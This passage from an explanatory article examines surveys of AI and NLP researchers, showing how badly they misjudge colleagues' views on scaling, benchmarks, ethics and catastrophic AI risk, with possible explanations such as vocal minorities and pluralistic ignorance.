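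Laura Weidinger, who has studied the social harms of language models at Google DeepMind, is concerned about present harms and also wants limits on frontier AI. She compared AI to electricity, as *AI as Normal Technology* does, but drew a different conclusion. In her comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, she wrote that if AI will be that transformational, "we better be intentional about how it is introduced to the world." She called a race without assurances about governance, safety or the public interest "mindless."

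Weidinger's combination of views seems to be fairly common. In the NLP survey, the second-best scale for describing differences between respondents linked concern about AGI with concern about misuse and about the carbon footprint of training large models. An AI catastrophe also seemed plausible to 46 percent of women and 53 percent of people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority, two of the groups that biased systems are most likely to harm. Michael and colleagues suggest that the harm AI already does to these groups may have made them doubt that people would manage more dangerous technology well.

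### What researchers think their colleagues believe

The camps look real to people in the field even though many researchers hold mixed views, partly because researchers can be badly wrong about what their colleagues think. Michael and colleagues measured these beliefs about other people's beliefs, called second-order beliefs, by asking respondents to guess what share of the field would agree with each statement, choosing from five bands such as 20 to 40 percent. The table shows four of the largest errors.

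| Statement, shortened | Average guess | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models | 65% | 88% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 47% | 25% |

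More confident respondents did not guess more accurately. Those who were "completely confident" in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 points for those who were "slightly confident."

Five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 36 percent of the survey's respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison. And 23 percent of all respondents both found such a catastrophe plausible and expected NLP research to be good for the world.

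Researchers may have overestimated belief in scaling because the believers post more often. Suppose 170 of 1,000 researchers believe that scaling will solve nearly everything, and the other 830 don't. If each believer posts about it 4.3 times as often as each doubter, believers will write about 47 percent of the posts. A colleague who judged opinion by those posts would guess 47 percent, which was the average guess in the survey. This explanation is plausible because 18 percent of respondents posted routinely on Twitter, while 58 percent followed it without posting often.

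Michael and colleagues also consider a more mundane explanation. People who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near 50 percent. All four average guesses in the table are closer to 50 percent than the true figures are, so uncertainty alone could have produced them.

But it can't explain the errors on some other statements. About half of the respondents thought that language models would need explicit linguistic structure, or built-in assumptions designed by experts, to solve some important problems. The average guesses for these two statements were 12 to 19 points too low, which put them further from 50 percent than the true figures were. People would underestimate support for these views, which are the main alternative to scaling, if they mostly heard from enthusiasts for scaling. Similarly, a researcher who mostly hears about AI risk from people whose estimates are as far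 apart as Roman Yampolskiy's and Yann LeCun's could easily conclude that her field consists of two camps.

Newer studies of what AI researchers think their peers believe are rare and cover narrower questions. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 44 percent of those asked thought they didn't disagree much with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 10 percent thought they disagreed a lot. Their forecasts varied enormously, so some of them probably underestimated how much they disagreed.

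*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) had a more encouraging result. Several groups of experts estimated what share of citizens would believe that digital minds exist ten years after the first one is created, and then guessed their own group's median answer. Experts in AI research and policy guessed 53.9 percent, and the actual median was 57.5 percent. The other groups were off by 4 to 9 points, and none of the errors was statistically significant. But this test was easier, because all the correct answers were between 55 and 66 percent, so even guesses near the middle of the scale would have been fairly close. The topic also had no well-known rival camps that could have skewed the experts' guesses.

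People can misjudge their peers' views even when nobody is outspoken. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes a classic example, Prentice and Miller's 1993 research on drinking at Princeton University. Students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student was. Those who thought their views were unusual were less likely to act on them and more likely to feel alienated. Similarly, an employee at a frontier AI company who wrongly thinks her colleagues are unworried could be less inclined to speak up, and her silence could make her look unworried to them. Nobody seems to have asked employees of these companies to guess what their colleagues believe about extinction, open weights or regulation.
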